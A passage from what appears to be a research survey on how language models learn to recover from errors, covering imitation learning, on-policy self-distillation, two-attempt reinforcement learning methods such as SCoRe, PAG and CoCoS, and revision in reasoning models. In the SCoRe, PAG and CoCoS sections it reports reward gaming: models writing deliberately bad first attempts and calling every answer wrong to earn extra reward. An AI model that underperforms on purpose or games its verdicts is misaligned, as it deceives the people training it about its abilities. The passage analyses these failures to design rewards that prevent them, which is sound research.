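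They also trained neural networks to control simulated robots with a hidden target speed. Plain imitators did worse when they saw the last five steps than when they saw only the current one. DAgger had no similar drop. This supports the theory, but with only four runs per method and a memory of five steps, it gives little evidence about long histories.

### Learning without a teacher to ask

Experts are often unavailable during training. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, replace the expert's answers with practice in the environment. Their method has three parts:

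1. The learner explores, and an inference network learns to estimate the latent variable from the results of its actions.
2. The inference network estimates the latent variable behind each of the expert's recordings.
3. A policy learns to imitate the expert, using that estimate as an extra input.

The learner explores without access to the latent variable, so the inference network can learn only from the results, and it continues to do so when the policy is in use.

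In the five-armed bandit, this method closely matched the correct calculation, while plain imitation reproduced the self-delusion. Vuorio and colleagues then tried three control tasks, including a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls could be swapped without the learner's knowledge. DAgger quickly approached the performance of an imitator trained with access to the latent variable. The new method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third, while plain imitation did much worse. All the learners had unlimited expert data, so the experiments isolate the effect of the latent variable and don't measure how much data the method needs.

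Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recordings alone can suffice if each one is infinitely long and includes every action in every state infinitely often. A very long recording of the bandit expert nearly meets this condition. The expert pulls every arm many times, so the payouts alone reveal the best one. The prize-or-frog expert never opens the wrong box, so no number of recordings would help. The proof is consistent with *Shaking the foundations*, where Ortega and colleagues rule out learning from recordings alone only without further assumptions.

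### On-policy distillation

A language model's teacher is usually another language model. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Traditional distillation uses fixed texts and so has the usual problem of distribution shift. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues introduced generalised knowledge distillation, which can apply the teacher to texts the student has written. Researchers now usually call this on-policy distillation. If the student answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, …, y_N, the loss is

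(1/N) Σₙ D( p_T(· | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) )

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and D measures the gap between them, often as a KL divergence. As in DAgger, the student writes the history and the teacher supplies the targets.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching the reasoning performance of the Qwen3 models with a fraction of the compute used by reinforcement learning. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* gives the figures as 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920. This saving requires a stronger teacher to exist already.

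An ordinary teacher can correct distribution shift without correcting self-delusion. It reads the same context as the student and may also have learned by imitation. If the student has written that cheeseburgers are on the menu, a teacher that can't see the menu may treat the statement as true too. It will then give high probabilities to text that builds on the statement, training the student to do the same.

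### A teacher that has seen the answer

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the problem, while the teacher's adds a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student writes an answer, and the teacher only computes next-token probabilities along it, which serve as p_T in the loss. The loss updates only the student's probabilities, because otherwise training could reduce the gap between the two by making the teacher ignore the solution.

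In one version of the method, each token receives a reward of log(p_T/p_S), where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher's probability is twice the student's, the reward is +0.7. The student can therefore learn which tokens to change in a wrong answer without anyone marking the mistake.

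Zhao and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation did better than GRPO on all three competition-maths tests after the same number of training steps. Self-distillation's practice answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for GRPO. Within 100 steps, the answers in more than half of GRPO's batches were all right or all wrong, so GRPO had no difference between them to learn from.

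The teacher and student differed more on stylistic words than on mathematical ones. Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss, so that style would not dominate training.

The extra information can also be feedback on the student's attempt, as in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). *MulFeRL* (2026) describes how the teacher rescores the student's original tokens with written comments in its context, and how the student learns to match those scores without seeing the comments.

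A teacher with extra information comes close to counterfactual teaching. With the menu in its prompt, it doesn't need to infer the menu from what the student wrote. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a matching result for the KL divergence that weights each token by the teacher's probability. The best possible student matches the teacher's predictions averaged over the extra information the teacher might have had, given what the student can see. If the extra information is a reference solution, the student's text can't shift that average towards one solution, because the student wrote it without seeing any.

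### When the student cannot use what the teacher knows

*Overcoming Scaling Limits* measured how much the extra information helps a model recover. The experimenters had a 1.7-billion-parameter model continue its own failed attempts with different material in its prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Attempts recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the student) | 37% |
| An unrelated solution | 32% |
| The reasoning without the answer | 51% |
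| The final answer only | 61% |
| The full solution | 77% |

The teacher often recovers by using an answer the student can't see. A maths problem determines its own solution, so the student may learn to work out some of what the teacher read. Where it can't, matching the teacher's average prediction means spreading its probability over several continuations. The paper predicts that training can therefore make the student more uncertain.

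*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports an extreme case in agents that act over many turns. During self-distillation of Qwen3-4B, the entropy of the model's choices, a measure of their randomness, rose from 0.009 to 1.27 by step 12, and the training reward fell to zero. The validation score fell from 0.133 at step 5 to 0.098 at step 10 and zero at step 15. Under GRPO, entropy never rose above 0.009. The paper attributes the collapse to targets that the student can't reach without the teacher's information.

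A student can also copy the style of a teacher that has extra information without gaining that information. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that saw only the question began to mention "the given solution". *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes experiments in which giving the teacher extra information lowered the accuracy of models already trained to reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms. According to the review, a teacher that knows the answer stops hesitating. This is a serious problem for error recovery, because the student may lose the doubts that would have led it to check its work.

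Even a teacher that knows the solution may not find the student's mistake. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites evidence that locating an error in reasoning can require written reasoning, which a teacher that only assigns probabilities doesn't produce.

Some of the gains from self-distillation may not come from the teacher's knowledge. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a control in which the teacher received 10n + 1 in place of each correct answer n, so that 14 became 141. For both models tested, training with the altered answers gave better results than training with the correct ones. This shows that the answer need not be literally correct, but it may still have been useful, since a model could in principle recover n from the altered number. When the teacher's only extra information was the answer, training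 improved Qwen3-1.7B but left OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model already trained to reason, worse than when it started.

### Why an informed teacher never looks

Suppose a player of the prize-or-frog game can peek into the boxes before opening one, but peeking lowers the score by 0.1. A prize is worth +1 and a frog −1. The teacher is given the prize's location, so it never peeks. Its answer is "open box 1" in half the games and "open box 2" in the other half.

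The pupil learns to open each box with probability ½ and never to peek. Its average reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. A player who peeks first always finds the prize and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The pupil correctly expects to find a prize only half the time, so counterfactual teaching has removed its false belief but has not taught it to seek the information it lacks. More games don't help, because the teacher gives the same answers in every one. If a program forced the pupil to peek during training, the pupil would learn to open the right box after peeking, but the teacher would still never tell it to peek.

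This weakness is hard to see in the bandit problem because every pull provides information as a by-product. Vuorio and colleagues note that even there, a policy that treats its past actions as interventions may not identify the latent variable as fast as possible.

The teacher could instead report how much each action is worth. It values peeking at 0.9, while each box is worth +1 in half the games and −1 in the other half, an average of 0, so the pupil would learn to peek. But if the pupil could also make a useless pause, with a penalty of 0.05, the teacher would value the pause at 0.95, because the teacher would open the right box afterwards. The pupil would prefer pausing to peeking, and would pause again at every turn. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof that interactive imitation can converge to an approximation called QMDP, which makes the same mistake because it values actions as if all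 uncertainty would disappear after the next step.

*PAST* (2026) gives an example in which a student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. The student has to write a string of T identical bits, either all 0s or all 1s, and initially chooses each bit at random. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt and always answers with its last bit, so a string written by the teacher would always be correct. But the student can't see that last bit in advance, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The teacher's answers therefore average ½ at every step, and the student doesn't change. With ten bits, it continues to succeed about 0.2% of the time. It could succeed every time by repeating its first bit, but it never learns to do this from the teacher's answers.

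A fast-food assistant that can't see the menu is in the same position if its teacher has the menu in the prompt. The teacher names the right dishes and has no reason to say "let me check". A teacher that also can't see the menu, but has learned to look things up, could demonstrate checking. Without such a teacher, the assistant has to try checking for itself, and it can learn from a reward for the final result that checking helps.

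## Reinforcement learning on a second attempt

When a program can check the final answer, a reward can replace the teacher. The simplest way to use such a reward for error recovery is to give the model two attempts at each problem. The model answers, receives a fixed instruction to look for mistakes, and answers again. Training rewards a correct second answer.

The message doesn't indicate whether the first answer was right, so the model has to judge for itself. Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without outside feedback on correctness.

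### Asking a model to check itself

At first, researchers simply asked models to check their work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second, because it corrected 23 wrong answers and changed 79 right answers to wrong ones.

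Some earlier studies reported gains from prompting, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to easier conditions. Some used the correct answers during revision, and another began with weak prompts, which made the first answers unusually easy to improve.

A model that knows which of its answers are wrong can revise only those, so it can't lower its accuracy, and even a random retry will sometimes raise it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models write their reasoning in separate steps, name the first wrong step, and start again from the step before it. When a perfect checker picked out the wrong answers, this method produced gains of 20–40%. Without the checker, it still helped on balance, but other prompting methods could spoil more answers than they fixed.

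Welleck and colleagues then trained a separate corrector model, so a developer had to run two models. *Recursive Introspection* (2024), by Qu, Zhang and colleagues, describes RISE, which trains a single model on its own attempts over several rounds, guided by a reward function. According to Kumar and colleagues, RISE relied largely on a teacher for its corrections, and early results without one showed only minor gains over five attempts.

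### Supervised training on two attempts

Kumar and colleagues first tested whether supervised fine-tuning on the model's own attempts would be enough. They collected two-attempt transcripts from Gemini 1.5 Flash and built two kinds of training data. STaR keeps the transcripts in which a wrong answer became right. Pair-SFT, based on Welleck and colleagues' method, pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also made an extended version of each dataset by adding examples in which both answers were right.

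In the table, "repaired" is the share of all problems that went from wrong to right, and "spoiled" is the share that went from right to wrong. Second-attempt accuracy equals first-attempt accuracy plus the repaired share minus the spoiled share. All figures are percentages.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
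| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, extended | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the basic STaR data, the second answer always differs from the first, so the model never practises keeping a right answer. Adding examples of this nearly stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but also halved the number of wrong answers it corrected. Adding them to Pair-SFT stopped both kinds of change entirely. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for training that produces a good first attempt but no real revision.

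They also found distribution shift during Pair-SFT training. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting the first answers it was now writing itself. Training had changed the model's first answers, but the mistakes in the data stayed the same.

The programming tests show a similar gap. On faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, Pair-SFT raised accuracy after correction from 47.3% to 59.8%. On the model's own programs for the HumanEval benchmark, a second attempt lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%. These tests differ in their problems as well as in the source of the errors, since the PaLM 2 programs came from MBPP, the collection used for training, and HumanEval contains different problems.

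### Why ordinary reinforcement learning stops revising

On-policy reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, because the model always practises on its current first answers. Kumar and colleagues tried the obvious version, which rewards only the second attempt. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

They explain this by noting that two strategies earn the same reward on the training problems. A model can learn to repair its first answer, or to get the first answer right and then copy it. A large model can learn good first answers to the training problems, so it can earn the reward without learning to revise. On new problems its first answers are wrong more often, and copying leaves those errors in place.

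The starting model's poor revisions also encourage copying. On the MATH test, it changed more than three correct answers to wrong ones for each wrong answer it corrected. If it behaves similarly on training problems, keeping an answer will usually earn more reward than changing it, so training will first teach the model to keep its answers. The model will then make fewer corrections for later training to reinforce.

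### The two stages of SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, first makes copying unprofitable. In Stage I, training maximises the average of

r₂ − β₂ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The KL penalty in this formula applies only to the first attempt. Its weight β₂ is 0.1 for maths and 0.25 for programming, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary KL penalty that applies throughout training.

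The strong penalty keeps the first answers, including their mistakes, close to those of the original model. The model can therefore increase its reward mainly by improving its second attempts. Better first answers would be useful in the finished model, but Stage I only prepares a starting point for Stage II.

Stage II drops the strong penalty and rewards both attempts. It also adds a bonus to the second attempt, α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ is the first attempt's score and α is 10. The four possible outcomes are:

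| First answer, then second | r₁ | r₂ | Bonus | Second attempt's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model earns a total of 11 across both attempts if it corrects a wrong first answer, and 2 if it keeps a right one. If training credited this total to both attempts, the model could gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so the first attempt earns 1 if it is right and gets none of the bonus.

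By the time the model writes its second answer, the first is fixed. If the first was right, the reward is 1 for a right second answer and −10 for a wrong one. If the first was wrong, the rewards are 11 and 0. Either way, a right second answer gets 11 more than a wrong one, where without the bonus it would get 1 more. The bonus therefore gives the second attempt more weight relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty, without changing which second answer is best.

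In one of the paper's examples, the trained model corrected its own error when finding the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, multiplied to get 24, and gave the correct remainder of 3. Using a different method made it less likely to repeat the mistake. Kumar and colleagues found that SCoRe was especially good at correcting calculations and tended to write out more steps on the second attempt.

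### What the 15.6 points consist of

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths and Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming. The figures are percentages of all problems, except the change, which is in percentage points.

| Measure | MATH, before | MATH, SCoRe | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 52.6 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| Second attempt | 41.4 | 64.4 | 56.7 | 64.6 |
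| Change | −11.2 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +12.2 |
| Repaired | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| Spoiled | 15.8 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

The abstract reports a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH, from −11.2 to +4.4. The model gained 14.4 of those points by changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 by correcting more wrong answers. A model that always copied its first answer would have improved by 11.2 points on this measure without correcting anything.

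The paper also reports that SCoRe repairs 14.5% of wrong first answers, and the original model 9.5%. The 5.8% and 4.6% in the table are shares of all problems. The fall from 15.8% to 1.4% is also in shares of all problems, although the paper describes it as a change in the proportion of correct answers changed to wrong ones. As a share of correct first answers, the fall is from 30% to 2.3%.

SCoRe repaired 29 of its 200 wrong answers, and the original model repaired 23 of 237. That difference could be due to chance. But SCoRe's remaining errors were probably harder to repair, since it had solved more problems on the first attempt.

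The HumanEval results are better evidence of real revision. The trained model fixed 25 of the 164 programs, almost twice as many as the original model, and broke 5. Its first attempts were slightly less accurate than before training, so better first answers can't explain the result. It had also trained on a different set of problems.

### Which parts of SCoRe matter

Kumar and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time and repeated the MATH test.

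| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on a single attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning on a single attempt gave the best first answers, but its answers got worse when it was asked for a second attempt, so learning to answer better did not teach it to revise. Its first answers are still a strong baseline for SCoRe, whose second answers were only 2.6 points more accurate, a difference of 13 problems, and needed about twice as much output.

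A developer could use the extra output for independent attempts and take the most common answer. With 32 solutions per problem, this raised SCoRe's accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 attempts and revising each one, which also produces 32 solutions, raised it by 10.5 points.

The evidence for the separate parts is weaker. Leaving out Stage I or the bonus reduced the gain between attempts by about two points, or roughly ten problems, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

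Replacing REINFORCE, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in Stage II, with STaR had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on the second attempt by six points. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that on-policy samples are especially important for self-correction. But STaR also learns only from successes, while their version of REINFORCE can make unsuccessful attempts less probable. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

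SCoRe isn't always fully on-policy. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues added first answers from the original model and had the current model only revise them. They found this especially useful when training data were limited.

### Judging an answer before revising it

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) separates the decision to revise from the revision. The model answers, writes a check of its answer, and gives a verdict. It tries again only if it judges the answer wrong. Each correct answer and each correct verdict earns a reward of 1. The revised answer can also earn a bonus like SCoRe's.

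Here too, each turn has to receive only its own reward. When Jiang and colleagues let later rewards count towards the verdict, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because doing so gave it another chance to earn a reward. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) assigns separate credit to two attempts within a single output. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the second attempt was more accurate than the first at every sampling budget tested on MATH500, the 500-problem set that Kumar and colleagues used.

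Kumar and colleagues had not published their code, so Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version of SCoRe. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after revision. The Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3-8B results are for MATH500, and the Qwen2.5-7B results are averages over four maths tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
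| Two attempts, no safeguards | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

Plain two-attempt training matched SCoRe on two of the three models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed still fell rapidly, as Kumar and colleagues had reported, but the few remaining changes were evidently useful enough to raise accuracy by almost two points. The share of changed answers alone therefore doesn't show how harmful such a collapse is.

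PAG had the highest final accuracy on all three models, but it led SCoRe by only 0.9 to 1.5 points. The collapse returned when the model revised every answer without a verdict.

After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was much better at judging its answers than at revising them. It accepted 91% of its right answers and flagged 66% of its wrong ones. About 38% of its first answers were wrong, so it correctly flagged about a quarter of them all, but revision raised accuracy by only three points.

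Before training, the same model flagged only 4% of its wrong answers, but this probably understates its ability to judge them. It also accepted only 53% of its right answers, so unless it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, many of its checks must have ended without a readable verdict. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning the required format.

### When Stage I fails

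SCoRe's first stage assumes that the model sometimes changes its answer when asked. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B rarely does. Of its incorrect second programs, 93% were almost identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

If the model writes nearly the same text both times, the reward and the KL penalty in Stage I conflict. The reward encourages the model to change its second answer, but the strong KL penalty, meant to keep the first answer as it was, restrains both. In Cho and colleagues' run, the KL term grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. When they first fine-tuned the model to write different second answers, it trained without collapsing. Jiang and colleagues got SCoRe to work on a model of the same size, but they used an instruction-tuned version and trained it on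 maths.

Cho and colleagues replaced Stage I with a different reward, which they call CoCoS:

(r₂ − r₁) + γr₁

Each r is the share of tests that a program passes, so partial improvements count. Cho and colleagues set γ to 0.5. With γ at 0, the reward depends only on the difference in r between attempts, and the model learned to write bad first programs. With γ at 1, the reward depends only on the second program, and the model failed to learn self-correction.

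Unlike SCoRe, CoCoS credits the whole reward to both attempts. At γ = 0.5, keeping a fully correct first program earns 0.5, while replacing a program that passes no tests with one that passes them all earns 1. A model would therefore earn more on average by writing a bad first program if it could repair it more than about half the time. The trained Qwen model repaired only about 20% of its wrong programs, so a good first attempt still earned more on average. A model that was much better at repair might need a different value of γ.

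On MBPP, CoCoS raised Qwen's accuracy from 45.0% on the first attempt to 54.2% on the second. It repaired 11.0% of all programs and broke 1.8%. With a pass-or-fail reward, accuracy on the second attempt was 51.2%.

The results for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B show why the change between attempts is a poor measure by itself. Training only the second attempt produced a gain of 19.0 points, from 36.4% to 55.4%. CoCoS produced a gain of 12.2 points, from 48.2% to 60.4%, but scored higher on both attempts.

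### Defending an answer against an objection

In a conversation, a model often reconsiders because someone has disagreed with it, and the objection may be wrong. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) trains models for this case with a method called Self-Disagreement. The model answers a question, then writes the strongest case it can against its answer in a separate context, whether or not the answer was right. It then judges that objection and gives a final answer.

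A right first answer and a right final answer each earn 1, and a correct ruling on the objection earns 0.4. A right final answer earns 2 instead if the first answer and the objection's answer were both wrong. The model loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer or for ending on a wrong one after rejecting a valid objection. Repairing a wrong answer can't earn more than the 2.4 available for defending a right one, so the scheme doesn't reward deliberate mistakes. The objection earns nothing, so the model has no incentive to make its objections easy to dismiss.

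Abbasloo and Cheng also trained their own version of SCoRe. In one test, they gave several versions of Qwen3-8B the same first answers and objections, written by Gemini-3.8-flash. The table covers nine benchmarks. The middle columns include only cases where either the first answer or the objection was right, but not both.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right objection | Final accuracy |
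|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| Reward for a single answer | 28.1% | 97.7% | 51.4% |
| SCoRe | 26.9% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| Self-Disagreement | 78.0% | 73.4% | 66.4% |

The first three versions accepted almost any objection. Self-Disagreement made the model much better at defending right answers, though it also rejected more of the valid objections. Telling the original model to keep its answer unless the objection proved it wrong did not have the same effect.

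For SCoRe, this is a test of transfer, because its training contained no counterarguments. Abbasloo and Cheng also trained it for only 250 steps, compared with 3,000 in the original maths experiment. The table therefore doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues' results, but it shows that a model can learn to revise on request without learning to withstand bad objections.

When the model had to answer its own objections, its accuracy barely improved. Across the same nine benchmarks, Self-Disagreement gave 55.6% accuracy on first answers and 55.9% on final ones. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 36.9% and 37.8%. The untrained models lost 3.3 and 7.1 points between first and final answers, so training again helped mainly by getting the models to keep right answers. Objections from a stronger model helped more because they could supply answers that the trained model had not found.

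The content of the objection mattered during training. Objections to the model's particular answer produced a gain of 5.9 points over the original Qwen model, compared with 2.7 for objections that didn't depend on the answer. Objections from a larger model in the same family produced a gain of 5.1, so a second model was unnecessary.

### More attempts and less reliable rewards

Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe on only one revision. When they asked for up to ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues trained PAG with up to four attempts and tested it with eight. Compared with training on two attempts, training on three raised final accuracy by 0.3 points and training on four raised it by 1.0.

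A model can also change its answer again when the challenge is repeated. Abbasloo and Cheng's Qwen model was right every time over three rounds of its own objections on 70.0% of questions after Self-Disagreement training, and on 52.9% after SCoRe training.

In all these methods, a program or a fixed procedure decides when the model gets to reconsider. Cho and colleagues tested CoCoS with five new wordings of the request to revise. Accuracy on the second attempt fell by an average of only 0.8 points, so the skill did not depend on one exact sentence. The test didn't cover conversations in which nobody asks for a revision.

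Training also requires a reliable way to score answers. Kumar and colleagues used known maths answers and program tests, neither of which is available for most essays or advice. For some other tasks, the agent's environment can supply a reward. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an agent act, reflect in writing on the outcome, and learn to use the lesson in later attempts. The paper reports gains of up to 81% over other reinforcement-learning methods in complex environments and up to 11% on reasoning tasks that use tools.

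*R³L* (2026) also has an agent reflect and retry. During training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's retry earned a higher reward than its first attempt 73.9% of the time on simulated household tasks and 36.5% of the time on simulated shopping. Some retries would have done better by luck even without the reflection. Both methods give the model information about what happened, so their results don't measure intrinsic self-correction.

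A reward can reinforce only repairs that the model sometimes makes. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an attempt to teach models that reasoned poorly in Korean to correct themselves in that language. The experimenters gave the trained models 100 failed solutions from each of two maths benchmarks. Reinforcement learning had not taught the models to correct themselves in Korean or effectively improved their reasoning in it.

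Kumar and colleagues noticed that the model trained with SCoRe occasionally corrected itself partway through a single answer without being asked, although the method's two-attempt format didn't require this.

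## Error recovery in reasoning models and agents trained on outcome rewards

Reasoning models routinely revise their work without being asked, which SCoRe's model did only occasionally. Before answering, they write out a long chain of thought in ordinary language, and they can go back on a step at any point. Their training often relies on an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result is right, so a mistake doesn't lower the reward if the model corrects it in time.

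### How the reward reaches a correction

GRPO, the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues compared with self-distillation, has the model write a group of G answers y₁, …, y_G to the same problem x. Answer i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In its simplest form, the algorithm moves the model's parameters in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ [(rᵢ − r̄) / s] ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that makes answer i more probable. The fraction in square brackets is the answer's advantage. Answers that beat the group's average become more probable and the rest become less probable. Versions in practical use also limit the size of each update, and some add a KL penalty.

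Suppose the model writes eight answers and four are right. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose also that six of the answers contain the same slip:

| What happens in the answer | Answers | Result | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slip | 2 | Right | +2 |
| A slip, then "Wait" and a correction | 2 | Right | +2 |
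| A slip, then straight on | 4 | Wrong | −4 |

The correction appears only in right answers, so training makes it more likely and makes continuing without a correction less likely. The slip also becomes less likely, because it appears in all six of the lower answers, whose advantages add up to −2. The same reward therefore lowers the error rate and raises the correction rate, although nobody marked where the error was.

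Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so the two corrected answers also reinforce the slip they contain. Training discourages the slip on balance only because most slips lead to wrong answers. If the model repaired all six, all eight answers would earn the same reward and the group would provide no training signal. Outcome rewards therefore stop discouraging errors that a model reliably repairs, just as RLBF's rewards stopped discouraging violations that its models could delete.

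Training strongly reinforces rare repairs on hard problems. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.6, while each wrong answer's is about −0.4.

### Whether training creates revision or amplifies it

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made this effect famous. DeepSeek trained a base model with GRPO, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to stop and re-examine its steps. The paper calls one such passage an "aha moment".

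*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputed that this behaviour was new, because the base model already wrote such passages before reinforcement learning. It also traced part of the growth in length to GRPO's original formula, which divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens is therefore penalised half as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000. Because this favours length in wrong answers, longer answers are poor evidence of more revision.

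In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested what a model must already do for outcome rewards to work. They trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

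Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate around training step 30, as the model checked results and abandoned failing attempts more often. It had done both to some extent before training. Llama had rarely done either, and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B seldom backtracked.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by fine-tuning Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before reinforcement learning. Solutions that included backtracking let Llama match or exceed Qwen. Solutions with placeholder tokens in place of reasoning left it at roughly 30–35%, so extra length alone didn't help. Solutions that showed the right behaviours but ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones.

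As a broader intervention, they also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text that a larger model had rewritten as questions, reasoning and answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama came close to Qwen when this text was rich in checking and backtracking, but showed limited improvement when it contained little of either.

These results favour amplification. The formula explains why, since a behaviour that appears in none of the sampled answers adds nothing to the sum. Gandhi and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and sampled four answers per problem, so a behaviour present in one answer in 1,000 would appear in about one group in 250. Amplification can still change a model a great deal. A behaviour that grows from 1% of answers to half of them would look new to anyone who had read only a few of the base model's answers.

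The experiments also suggest that demonstrations can teach a model what a correction looks like, and that rewards on its own attempts can teach it when to make one. This fits the weak results that Wu and colleagues got from error injection. However, Countdown is an easy test of this idea because a failed attempt visibly misses the target total, whereas a wrong step in a proof may look like a correct one.

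Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and went straight to the next combination, so a count of correction phrases would have missed much of its revising.

### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error even when it is capable of doing so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested for this by placing identical errors either in the user's message, which the model replies to, or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model continues. The errors included wrong answers to trivial questions and flawed maths solutions written by other language models.

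Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is its own rather than a user's. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own answer.

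The two conditions differ in more than who made the mistake. The model is expected to reply to a user's message, whereas its own answer looks finished once it reads "The answer is 3.", so the most likely next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

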